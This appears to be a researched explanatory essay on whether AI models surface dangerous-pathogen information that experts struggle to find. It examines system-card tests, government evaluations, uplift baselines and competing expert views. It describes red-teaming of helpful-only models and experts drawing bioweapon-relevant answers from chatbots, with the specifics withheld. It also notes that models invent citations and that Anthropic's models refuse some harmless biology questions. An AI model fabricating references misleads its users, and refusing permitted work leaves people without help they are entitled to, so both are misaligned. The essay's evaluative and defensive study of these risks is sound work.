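# Can AI systems find information on dangerous pathogens that experts struggle to find online, and does it matter?

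## Where the claim comes from and what it says

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text that include a good deal of microbiology. They can therefore answer questions about pathogens, the viruses, bacteria and fungi that cause disease. Some of those answers might help a person build a biological weapon. How much they would help depends partly on what that person could have found without the model. This is why it matters whether AI systems can, as claimed, find information on dangerous pathogens that even trained specialists struggle to find online.

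The claim reached governments in January 2025, in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired. The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ninety-six experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report summarizes existing research and includes no new experiments. The claim appears in the first key point of the section on biological and chemical attacks. There, the report says that new language models can produce step-by-step instructions that surpass the plans of experts with a PhD, and can "surface information that experts struggle to find online". The same sentence adds that the practical usefulness of this to novices "remains uncertain".

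Jackson (2025) quoted the part about experts but left out the caveat about novices in *UK's International AI Safety Report Shows Progress is at Breakneck Speed*, an article for the technology site TechRepublic.

A few pages after the box, Bengio and his co-writers make a stronger claim: that OpenAI's o1 model gives details that expert evaluators "could not find online", not just details they struggle to find. The only source cited for this is OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024. A system card is a document that a developer releases with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. The reference list marks the card with an asterisk, which indicates a source from a for-profit AI company. So a claim backed by 96 experts rests on a company's account of its own product, which doesn't make the claim wrong but is a reason to read the card closely.

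### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. The September card covers two early versions, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Testers learn little about a model's knowledge if it refuses to answer, so OpenAI used research versions without the extra safety training that its public models receive. Such versions are generally called *helpful-only models*.

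Two separate exercises in the card bear on the claim, and the 2025 report folds them into one sentence.

In the larger exercise, 44 expert biologists compared models' answers with answers written by human experts. The human answers came from earlier tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of May 2024, in which experts with internet access wrote long answers to questions about biological risk. OpenAI picked at random from the three best-scoring answers, adjusted the formatting so that style would not reveal the author, and paired each one with a model's answer to the same question. The evaluators judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to understand, and which described a procedure that would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. They made 5,575 comparisons across five model versions. In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) issued a second card, on the finished o1, using the same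 design with 46 evaluators. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won against the human expert, so 50% means a draw.

| Criterion | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview | o1 (December card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.5% | 67.4% | 72.4% | 75% |
| Ease of understanding | 61.2% | 50.6% | 69.5% | 69% |
| Ease of execution | 54.1% | 79.6% | 74.3% | 80% |

These are strong results, and the choice of opponent makes them stronger, since the models faced the best human answers and not average ones. (The 2025 report credits "o1" with 72% and 80%. In the September card the first figure belongs to o1-preview and the second to o1-mini. The finished model scored about the same, so little hangs on the slip.)

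But the comparison does not test whether information is hard to find. An evaluator may prefer an answer because it is complete, well organised, or free of a mistake that the human made. A clear answer containing only standard textbook material can beat a muddled one that took a day of library research. The evaluators also scored ease of execution by reading the procedures and predicting how the work would go.

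The claim about finding information comes from the smaller exercise, which OpenAI called expert probing. Six biologists spent a week answering long questions with access to o1-preview and the internet. In a survey afterwards, all six said the model sped up their searching. Two said it was significantly helpful in giving them information they "wouldn't have found online". Two said it helped organise results and put technical protocols in more lay terms.

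As far as the card shows, the sentence is based only on the survey answers of two experts out of six. The wording also changed at each step. The two experts said that they *would not have found* something, which is a guess about a search they may never have made. The body of the 2025 report says that expert evaluators *could not find* it, which implies that they looked. Because this appears in the same sentence as the 72%, a reader will naturally assume that the large panel of judges searched and failed. The summary box makes the claim about experts in general, who *struggle to find* it.

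### What OpenAI did not publish

Neither card shows how hard anyone searched. OpenAI did not report how many hours each expert worked during the week, how many questions each one answered, or how long anyone used an ordinary search engine before crediting the model. The o1 cards also omit how long the people who wrote the human answers in the larger exercise had to search.

OpenAI's overview of its tests describes expert probing as a comparison of how well experts do with and without the model, but the results include only the survey and some comments, with no score for either condition. OpenAI did not publish the survey's wording or the six experts' specialisms, or report whether anyone later checked if the two experts' finds were online after all. The December card describes the exercise again, now with o1, and gives the same numbers: six experts, a week, six who found it faster and two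 who would not have found something. It does not say whether these were the same six people.

OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some of these details. An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. For example, a botanist who publishes the exact location of the last wild specimens of an orchid may help collectors wipe it out. If the two experts' examples were what the claim implies, OpenAI could hardly have published them. But publishing the number of hours spent searching or the text of a survey question would endanger nobody.

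The main weakness in the evidence is that it doesn't show whether the hard-to-find information was true. The experts in September reported that the model consistently agreed with what they already knew, but that it often made up citations. That agreement is reassuring about facts they could check from memory, but the facts in question are ones they couldn't check that way. On a general test of about four thousand short factual questions, o1-preview answered 42% correctly, and OpenAI put its hallucination rate, the rate at which it made things up, at 44%. Experts would also fail to find a detail online if the model had invented it. There is no evidence that this happened to the two experts, but nothing OpenAI published rules it out.

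How o1 produced its answers also matters. OpenAI said in December that o1 tends to invent references when it has no internet search to verify them with. Without search, a model relies on *recall from training*, answering from what it absorbed earlier. When *browsing*, a model runs searches and reads pages while it works on the question. o1's training also went beyond the open web. OpenAI had licensed some non-public data, including paywalled content and specialised archives, though it also filtered out sensitive material that might help weapons development. A model could in principle know something that a free search would not turn up, because its developer had paid for access to it.

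OpenAI's own conclusion was narrower than the sentence based on it. It rated both early models "medium" for biological risk because they could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, and it called that risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. Non-experts, it said, would still lack hands-on laboratory skill. This is usually called *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, a baker knows from the feel of the dough when to stop kneading, which is hard to learn from a recipe that says "until elastic". OpenAI may well be right, but as Bengio and his co-writers noted, it had not tested how useful the models were to novices.

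### The government test of o1

The AI Safety Institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom (US AISI and UK AISI), both government bodies, also tested o1 before its release. Their joint report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published on 18 December 2024, compares o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the rival developer Anthropic. It found that o1 performed about as well as these models across cybersecurity, biology and software development, except in cryptography, where o1 did better. On a set of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best of the other models, and the problems it solved included three in cryptography that none of the others had.

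This official finding does little to contradict the more alarming one in the company's system card. One of the models that o1 only equalled was o1-preview, which had impressed the two experts in September, so matching it does not weaken their report. The published biology result also comes from a test of something else. US AISI gave o1 multiple-choice questions about biological research tasks, and it did about as well as the best of the comparison models, and better once it had specialist software. These questions have known answers, and they don't measure how easily a person could find those answers online. UK AISI also tested o1 in biology but decided not to publish the results. Both institutes called the work preliminary because they had limited time with the model and the version they received had trouble using tools.

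The joint test therefore neither confirms nor undermines the 2025 sentence. It does show that the finished o1 was not much better than its preview version in the areas the institutes measured, and OpenAI's two sets of win rates suggest the same.

### The search engine as a yardstick

The idea that a model's answers matter only in comparison with what people can find anyway predates o1. In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* described a project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months red teaming its model, which meant deliberately trying to draw out harmful biological knowledge. It reported that models at the time could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas studied. Anthropic thought that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor who otherwise had only the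 internet, and could let them do things they couldn't do before. It judged both effects "likely small today" but growing fast, and worried that the risks might become real within two or three years (between mid-2025 and mid-2026). It withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive to publish.

Near the end, Anthropic named an experiment that it thought important to repeat as models improved, which was to measure how much faster someone could produce harm with a model than with, for example, a search engine. Anthropic had not measured this in its own 150 hours of work. Experts had talked to a model and judged its answers, so the comparison with the internet was their estimate. OpenAI's 2024 paper *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* uses the same kind of comparison, and lists measuring the risk from AI as improvement over existing resources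 among its design principles.

*Uplift* is the usual term for how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The *baseline* is those other resources, usually ordinary internet search. Suppose that amateur clock repairers with a search engine fix five old clocks out of ten, and that similar amateurs who also have a chatbot fix seven. The uplift is two clocks in ten. If the first group had worked without the internet and fixed only one, the same chatbot would seem to add six clocks in ten, but only because the baseline was worse. A claim about uplift is therefore close to meaningless unless it states the baseline. The claim that "experts struggle" also depends on an unstated baseline, which includes who the experts are, what access to journals they have, and how long they search.

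By this standard, neither of the o1 exercises yielded a published measure of uplift. The larger one compared a model on its own to a person with the internet, so it didn't test what a person gains from having both. The smaller one did give people both, but OpenAI released no scores from it and no results for a group without the model. Earlier models had already been tested in controlled trials that included such a group, and Bengio and his co-writers summarize those trials as finding no significant improvement over the internet alone. They then present o1 as the exception, which it may have been, but the evidence for that came from a different and weaker kind of study.

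### Four claims in one sentence

"Information that experts struggle to find online" can mean at least four things, which differ in how alarming they are and in what evidence would support them. To return to the clock example, suppose somebody wants to know how to repair a particular nineteenth-century tower clock.

The information might be secret, as if the maker's drawings were sitting unpublished in a family's attic. A model that learned from text cannot repeat what no text contained, though it might work out a plausible repair from general principles. This is the most frightening reading of the 2025 sentence, but its writers do not seem to hold it. In the body of the section, they say that knowledge of how to create biological and chemical threats has long been accessible because it is *dual-use*, meaning that it serves legitimate science or medicine and could also serve harm. Doctors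 and vaccine makers need to read about dangerous microbes, so other people can read about them too.

The information might also be public but obscure. Suppose a clock society described the repair in its 1954 newsletter, under a name that the maker later dropped, and the scanned page has no searchable text. A search engine would miss it, but a patient librarian would find it in an afternoon. This is the most natural reading of the two experts' remark, and the one for which the missing figure for search hours matters most. The published survey result is consistent with both "I would not have found this in ten minutes" and "I would not have found this in a month", which mean very different things.

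A third possibility is that the information is public but scattered. The tooth counts of the gears are in a museum catalogue, the length of the pendulum is in some parish accounts, and the alloy of the springs is in a student's thesis. Each is easy to look up for a person who knows to look, but it is harder to see that the three belong together. OpenAI's evidence supports this reading better than either of the first two, since all six experts in each round said that the model made searching faster, and the December group found it effective at reviewing and synthesising the literature. In a separate exercise described in the December card, specialists from Signature Science, a firm that works on national security in the life sciences, took o1 through 34 scenarios about new chemical and biological threats. They found that it could synthesise published work well, but they did not find significant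 uplift, beyond existing resources, in designing feasible new threats.

Finally, the information might be easy to find but hard to interpret. The full repair manual is the first result in any search, but it is written for readers who know the trade's vocabulary and can tell which of two contradictory instructions applies to this clock. Here a model can help by explaining the material, as a tutor would. Two of the six experts in September valued something like this, mentioning lay explanations of technical protocols. But experts are poorly placed to judge how much this helps, because they can already read the manual and the explanations should help most the people who cannot.

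The second edition of the report, from February 2026, leans towards the third and fourth readings. It treats the relevant information as already accessible and says models help novices find it and put it in context faster. The claim is now about novices rather than experts, and about speed. The body of the 2025 edition already said much the same, that models help novices draw accessible information together and plan more quickly than with the internet alone, so the change is smaller than it looks. But that sentence was in the middle of a paragraph, while the line about experts was in the summary, where people would quote it.

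The newer wording, though it may sound milder, was not meant to suggest that the danger had shrunk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list among the main developments since the first edition that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a weaker finding than showing that it exists, and it reflects the limits of the tests as well as the abilities of the models. But the finding concerns novices, the group that OpenAI had left untested in 2024.

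## The main views on whether it adds risk

Few people in this debate deny that current models know a lot of biology or that laboratory work is harder than asking questions. The disagreement is about how much a model helps someone who could have used a search engine or a library instead, and whether that help makes an attack more likely. The three views below are a better guide to the arguments than to who holds them, because several of the experts hold parts of more than one view and Anthropic has argued on both sides.

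### Models remove a real barrier

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) is the fullest company statement of the worry. It argues that the internet is hard to learn from because web pages contradict one another, some are wrong, and none can answer a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A sufficiently good model might point the reader to the reliable pages, explain the practical know-how that papers leave out, and analyze data on the spot as a research assistant would. Anthropic's concern is that models could make scattered and hard-to-follow information easier to use, which requires no secret knowledge.

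Anthropic was explaining why it had switched on stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. It called the step precautionary and described the danger as low in probability and high in impact. In a footnote, it added that its staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

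Others share the worry but emphasise different things. Jasper Götting works at SecureBio, a non-profit that wrote a widely used test of virology troubleshooting. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* he describes a "stark qualitative difference" between typing one question and getting everything synthesised, and hunting for the pieces and probably failing. Thomas Inglesby directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. According to enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* analysis from September 2026, he thinks a malicious user gets far more from a model than from a simple search, because the user can keep asking new questions until the problem is solved.

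Search is also limited by what people know to ask. Someone stripping paint from an old window frame can read about scrapers and never learn that the paint may contain lead. A model asked about scrapers may well mention the lead unprompted. The four readings of the 2025 sentence do not quite cover this case, since the information is not hidden, scattered or difficult, and the person simply never looks for it.

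An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. He told the New York Times that the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", and he was so shaken that he went for a walk to clear his head. The newspaper's April 2026 report, which also ran in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), withheld the specifics at his request, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the product. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

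Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the newspaper transcripts of his conversations with three companies' chatbots. He withheld others that he judged too dangerous to share. The reporters saw more than a dozen conversations in all, some with publicly available models, and showed them to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. One specialist, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins, called some of the models' suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic".

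This testimony deserves some weight. Relman and Esvelt can judge whether the biology is sound, and a model that raises points a specialist had missed is doing more than repeating a textbook. But the New York Times report describes no attempt to find the same material with a search engine, so it cannot show how much the models added. It also doesn't indicate how many dull or useless conversations the experts had for each alarming one. The worst transcripts are secret, for good reasons, so outsiders have to take the experts' word for what was in them.

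### RAND's argument about tacit knowledge

The usual reassurance is that non-experts would still lack tacit knowledge, as OpenAI said in 2024 about its early o1 models. Brent and McKelvey (2025) call this a false sense of security in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research institute RAND.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author, defines tacit knowledge as what people can't easily articulate, so any part that someone does articulate is no longer tacit. It argues that "good hands" is a set of separate abilities rather than a single gift. These include choosing between alternatives, coping with a practical constraint and working out why something failed. People can put much of each ability into words, and so can a model that has learned from their words. For example, a baker who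 knows by feel when to stop kneading could tell a beginner to poke the dough and watch whether it springs back.

Their historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist, who had no real scientific training but taught himself enough chemistry from online sources to build a bomb. His notes show that he repeatedly had to diagnose problems and adjust, because following written instructions was not enough. Brent and McKelvey judge his work to have been more complex than the relevant laboratory work with viruses. They then questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and concluded that such models can already guide a motivated user. If this conclusion is right, companies' safety assessments are too optimistic, because they assume that the need for tacit knowledge will stop people and use tests that don't resemble a real project.

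The argument about definitions is good. It shows that "tacit" is not a fixed property of a skill, and that a safety assessment shouldn't treat it as one. The Breivik case is harder to square with the claim that AI adds risk than it first looks, because he managed without a language model. If a determined amateur can learn supposedly unteachable skills from ordinary web pages, the baseline is higher than people assumed, which leaves less for a model to add. He is also one man, chosen because he succeeded. Inglesby similarly points out that nobody knows how many biological plots failed, how many the authorities prevented, and how many the plotters abandoned as too difficult. The dialogues can show that a model produces correct guidance, but not that a novice could follow it or would have been lost without it.

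On this first view, AI could add risk even if it helps only a little. People who want to kill on a mass scale rarely have the skill to do it, and Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who fears that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He thinks there may be many such people, and that sooner or later one of them would act. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, points out that there is remarkably little terrorism. Most people don't want to do it, he says, and "They're busy." These positions don't quite contradict each other, because Amodei's argument requires only a few exceptions, but the size of the risk depends greatly on how many there are.

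### Models add little to what is already public

The most careful defence of the second view is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). Its thirteen writers came from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. They insist on judging models by "marginal risk", their term for the comparison behind uplift, and found the published evidence poor by that standard. One much-quoted early study had no internet-only group. The later studies that compared AI users with an internet-only group found either no statistically significant uplift or, in one case, a "minor" uplift reported in too little detail to judge. Three of the four studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific.

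Peppin and colleagues also quote the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models "do not provide new information" beyond what is already on the internet. They then argue that even if models did make information easier to get, an attacker would also need materials, equipment and trained people. They knew of no empirical study linking better access to information with success at these other parts of an attack. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. One of the two sources for that figure is Esvelt, who is among the most vocal people on the other side of the debate. Sceptics can take the figure as evidence that the barrier is high, while people who are worried about AI can point out that it could enlarge this group.

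Their demand for a baseline is plainly right, and it disposes of a good deal of loose talk. Their conclusion is harder to accept as it stands. They move from "no statistically significant uplift" to the statement that current models do not meaningfully increase the risk, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. (They mention the small samples themselves. The caption of their summary table also claims a non-significant increase in every comparison with the internet, when the table marks the significance of one of them as unclear.)

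The sceptics' argument that information is only one requirement among several works if the people with the practical skill also tend to have the knowledge, and works much less well if the two are unrelated. Suppose one amateur in two can work out the design of a telescope, one in a hundred can grind the mirror, and the two abilities are unrelated. One amateur in two hundred then ends up with a working telescope. If everyone is given an AI model that gets the design right, one in a hundred succeeds. Success is still rare, but it is twice as common, even though the mirror is as hard to grind as before. If instead everyone who can grind the mirror already understood the design, the model adds nothing, because everyone it helps fails at the mirror.

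Some of the lack of published evidence that Peppin and colleagues criticize is unavoidable. Bengio and his co-writers noted in January 2025 that testing is often illegal or otherwise off limits because of the danger of these weapons, and that governments and companies keep key evidence about attackers and their technical bottlenecks confidential. Outsiders would therefore see little published proof whether or not the danger was serious. The thin public record is thus only weak evidence against a serious danger, though it isn't evidence for one.

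Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, has reached a conclusion about the models of 2026 similar to the 2024 review's conclusion about earlier ones. In September 2026, according to enikos.gr, he said that models such as Claude had not yet fundamentally changed the level of risk and that their net effect on biosecurity was fairly limited. He expects that this may change as developers build models specifically for biological research, which learn from genetic data as well as text. Although he considers the present effect limited, he welcomed Anthropic's practice of monitoring requests for signs of dangerous intent. Inglesby, who appears in the same article, had broadly the same facts available but reached a different conclusion, and both conclusions are expert judgements rather than measurements.

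### The companies' replies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all responded to the New York Times report by saying that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. SFist, a San Francisco news site, summarized their position as a claim that the output was public information and did not enable real-world harm. Whether the information was public and whether it enabled harm are separate questions.

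Google said its biology experts had examined conversations between Esvelt and an earlier version of its model, Gemini, and found the information publicly available and not harmful. That answers the concern that the model revealed a secret, but it doesn't answer Götting or Inglesby, who grant that the sources are public and think the model contributes by collecting and explaining them. OpenAI gave a similar reply about a physician whom police in the Indian state of Gujarat had arrested and accused of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group. The lead investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-assisted search. OpenAI's spokesperson said public reports indicated that he had asked for things already accessible online. That may be true, and the case is still only an accusation. It suggests that people with bad intentions do use these tools, but it doesn't show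 whether the tools gave him anything he would otherwise have lacked.

Alexandra Sanderford, who leads safety work at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between "plausible-sounding text" and what someone would need to act. Her objection would hold even if the information were not available online, because a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete in ways that become clear only when someone tries to use it. She also accepted that AI posed risks, and said Anthropic made its models quick to refuse biological questions, even though they would refuse some harmless ones.

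Almost eight months earlier, an Anthropic essay had explained why the public should take this risk seriously. The essay is compatible with Sanderford's statement, because it dealt with what a model with its safeguards off might do for a non-expert, while Sanderford was commenting on particular transcripts. But the companies want customers to trust their products and governments to believe they are being careful, so a reader who has seen only one of these statements has an incomplete view of Anthropic's position.

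Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, makes Sanderford's point more strongly. She says in *Bio hazards* that a user who needs a model's help won't know when it is giving bad advice. The same article, published by Hindustan Times as *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, quotes Joe Torres, who worked on a laboratory trial with novices. He reports that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". If this is typical, the people who most need a model's help may benefit least from it, because they can't spot its errors.

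However, an unnamed scientist from the American Midwest told the New York Times that an answer he received was not entirely accurate but could still have helped a malicious person significantly. Errors protect the public mainly from people who can't spot them, since a wrong detail can ruin a project if it goes unnoticed but otherwise does limited damage.

### The effect depends on the user, and is growing

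Many of the specialists hold something close to this third view. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York who once worked at a Department of Defense laboratory, compares viruses to fine clocks. He asked the New York Times whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together, clearly implying that they could not. But he also said he was concerned about AI in the hands of experienced actors. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who has worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought that some of the transcripts could help skilled biologists refine their plans.

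Others think the gain goes to people with less expertise. A former official told Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that AI "takes people with some limited experience" and gives their experiments a better chance of success. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, criticises both those who expect a superhuman AI to invent a civilisation-ending virus and the biologists who expect AI to add nothing. It says the people to think about are the moderately skilled, who would still need access to the supply chain for biological materials.

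The middle group might plausibly gain most, because novices may be unable to judge the advice they get and experts may already know it. But this is only a guess about how help works, and those who say that the effect depends on the user disagree about which users are the concern. Amodei worries about AI helping the least skilled people, and Palacios about it helping the most skilled. A trial that finds no benefit for novices therefore doesn't address Palacios's concern. Manheim told Transformer that "biorisk is not one thing", and Anthropic says that its own evaluations concentrate on non-experts, but that this is far from the only way in which AI could contribute to the risk.

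This view also holds that findings can quickly go out of date as models improve. *how to solve ai biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Peppin and colleagues relied on an OpenAI exercise and a safety report on Anthropic's Claude 3, and that both companies changed their assessments within months. By April 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were approaching its "high" level of risk, and in May Anthropic published results with Claude Opus 4 that led it to tighten its protections. Anthropic makes the same point in a footnote. A 2023 experiment found no significant difference between plans made with and without a model, but models had improved greatly by mid-2025, and Anthropic's own trial with a similar design favoured the group with the model.

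This is a fair warning that reassuring findings go out of date quickly, but it does not refute the 2024 review, which claimed only that the models of its day posed no immediate risk and left open whether later ones would. A company's decision to raise its own risk rating is also not independent evidence, particularly when the company calls the decision precautionary. Alarming findings go out of date too, and Brent and McKelvey's paper, published on the last day of 2025, was about models from 2024.

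The baseline for measuring AI's effect is changing too. Transformer observes that most people now ask a chatbot what they would have typed into a search engine three years ago, and that web searches now come with AI-written overviews. An "internet only" group in 2026 may therefore be getting help from a model unless the experimenters block it. Measured uplift could then shrink even as everyone in the study, including the comparison group, became more capable, so a smaller uplift would not necessarily mean less risk.

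Supporters of the third view can explain almost any result. If a study finds no benefit, they can say that the models were old or the participants were the wrong people, and if it finds one, they can say that the growth has begun. For the view to be useful, they have to name in advance the group they expect to benefit, the size of the benefit and the generation of models. Peppin and colleagues already accept that later models might be different, and Endy expects that they may be. The second and third views therefore differ mainly on whether, while nobody knows, developers must show that a new model is safe or critics must show that it is dangerous.

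### Where the views part

These views differ on five largely separate questions, so someone can agree with Anthropic on one and with Peppin and colleagues on another.

One disagreement is about what models find. Google's reviewers saw public information in the transcripts they read, while Relman saw things in his that had not occurred to him. Both can be right, because a specialist may not think to look for a fact even if it is public. Testimony can't establish how often this happens. That requires giving skilled searchers the same questions and enough time, then checking whether what the model found was true.

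Even if a model finds excellent material, its user may be no better off. Inglesby expects people to get past problems by asking the model follow-up questions, while Ouagrham-Gormley expects its bad advice to cause new problems. Both effects could occur in the same conversation, and finding out which is larger requires comparing similar people with and without a model.

The risk also depends on whether information was ever the main obstacle. Brent and McKelvey think most of what stops people can be put into words. Axios reports that AI-assisted biology still involves a huge amount of manual laboratory work, which it considers a barrier to making weapons. If the manual work is what stops people, most of them will still fail even with better answers.

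People who agreed on a figure for uplift could still disagree about risk. Most of the experts the New York Times consulted thought a major biological catastrophe unlikely, but dozens also said that AI was one of several technologies that had meaningfully raised the danger. These views are compatible, because a small probability can double and remain small. Whether such an increase matters depends on how many people would try and how many would die if one of them succeeded, and participants in the debate have little more than impressions of either number.

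The last disagreement is over whether restricting models works. Esvelt wants companies to withhold a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. If models merely repeat the internet, this would deprive researchers of a useful tool and barely inconvenience an attacker. Restricting them makes sense if they help by assembling and explaining the information, even though every source stays online. The safeguards also have to be hard to get around, and Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compares the present ones to "a flimsy wooden fence". Whichever view is right, a rule strict enough to stop a model from helping to make a bioweapon may also get in the way of vaccine work. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information AI uses to make a vaccine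 can also "create a bioweapon".

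## Whether models find what skilled searchers miss

One reason published facts can be hard to find is that people use different words for the same thing. Europe PMC, a free search engine for the life sciences with more than 40 million records, matches keywords, so a search for the gene TP53 can miss a paper that mentions only p53, the protein it encodes. This example comes from *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which describes a search tool that researchers at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory built on top of Europe PMC. Specialists know most of the synonyms in their own field but fewer of those in neighboring fields.

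Other facts are hard to find by searching because of where they are stored. Scientists often put the details of a study in supplementary files, which may be PDFs, spreadsheets or images, and some results appear only in a figure or a specialised database. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on more than 1,900 biology research tasks. Web search made the models much better at retrieving facts from the main text of papers, but they scored much lower on supplementary files, and databases were among the hardest sources.

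Language is another barrier. A model that reads dozens of languages should have an advantage over most people here, but that advantage was limited in 2025. On *BrowseComp-ZH*, a test from that year with 289 questions about the Chinese-language web, most models scored below 10%, and the best system, OpenAI's Deep Research, scored 42.9%.

Sometimes no single document contains the whole answer. In *Knowledge database development by large language models*, Do, Kubicek-Sutherland and Gnanakaran (2026) point out that anyone looking up treatments for a viral disease has to consult journal papers, trial registries, regulators' databases and chemical repositories. These sources use inconsistent names and mix animal results with human ones. They had two models gather this material under human supervision, but published no test of its accuracy.

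### Recall, browsing and synthesis

A model that relies on recall answers from its training, without consulting documents. During training, its developer adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts text well. A fact that appears in thousands of documents affects those numbers strongly, but one that appears only once may not affect them at all. Recall is therefore poor for details found in a single obscure paper, which seem to be the kind of fact that the claim about struggling experts concerns. It does handle differences in vocabulary well, because the model learns which words appear in similar contexts.

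The EMBL tool browses the literature by using a language model to turn one question into as many as seven keyword searches with different synonyms. It collects up to 50 papers from each search, picks out the most promising paragraphs, and has the model compare them with the original question. The user gets a short list of sentences with their sources. Any biologist could do the same, but few would look through 350 papers to answer one question. The tool can't read the full text of some paywalled papers, and it ignores figures and supplements, so it misses some of the same information that human searchers do.

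Synthesis means combining facts from different documents into something that none of them states. In the classic example, from 1986, the American information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. He had done no experiments. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he worked by hand from the titles of papers.

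*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, describes the steps. A search on Raynaud's found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. A second search, on those blood properties but excluding anything that mentioned Raynaud's, found papers showing that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Together, the two sets of papers suggested that fish oil was worth trying for Raynaud's.

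Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Collaborative development of the Arrowsmith two node search interface*, the two groups of papers had no articles or authors in common and seldom cited each other. Laboratory and clinical studies later confirmed his predictions. Before 1986, even the most skilled searcher would have found no paper on fish oil and Raynaud's, although every piece of the argument was publicly available. Experts can therefore fail to find information even when none of it is secret.

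The example also shows why synthesis is harder than it looks in hindsight. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a computer listed everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's, ranked by the number of shared connections, and fish oil came 1,025th. (Magnesium, which Swanson linked to migraine, ranked 166th for that condition.) According to the same paper, Swanson didn't start from the disease alone and search outwards, as simplified accounts imply. If he already had fish oil in mind, he was checking a hunch, which is far easier than picking one link out of a thousand. A language model may well rank such links better than a program that counts connections. But somebody still has to work out which of its plausible suggestions are true, and in Swanson's case that took experiments.

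### Tests with literature searches

The best-documented comparison between models and skilled searchers uses LitQA2, a set of 248 questions from LAB-Bench, a collection of tests of biology research skills. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) report in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* that experts wrote each question about an obscure intermediate finding that appears in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. The team dropped any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from a different source.

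Nine people who had or were pursuing a PhD in biology or a related science then attempted subsets of the questions. They had about a week, could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions, and could earn $3 to $12 per question depending on how well they did. This is a much stronger baseline than a quick web search. The team compared them with PaperQA2, its own system for searching and reading papers. In 2026 the developers of the EMBL tool reran 91 of the questions with a newer model, GPT-5.4, without multiple-choice options.

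| Searcher | Format | Correct, of questions answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine biologists (2024) | Multiple choice | 73.8% | 67.7% |
| PaperQA2 (2024) | Multiple choice | 85.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 from memory (2026) | Open answer | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with web search (2026) | Open answer | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with the EMBL tool (2026) | Open answer | 82.6% | 78.9% |

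The word "superhuman" in the 2024 title is based on the first column of percentages. PaperQA2 declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions, so it made fewer mistakes than the biologists, but it found no more right answers. FutureHouse, a non-profit, wrote the test, built PaperQA2 and used the test to improve it. To check for overfitting, FutureHouse wrote 101 new questions after most of the engineering was done, and PaperQA2 did about as well on those.

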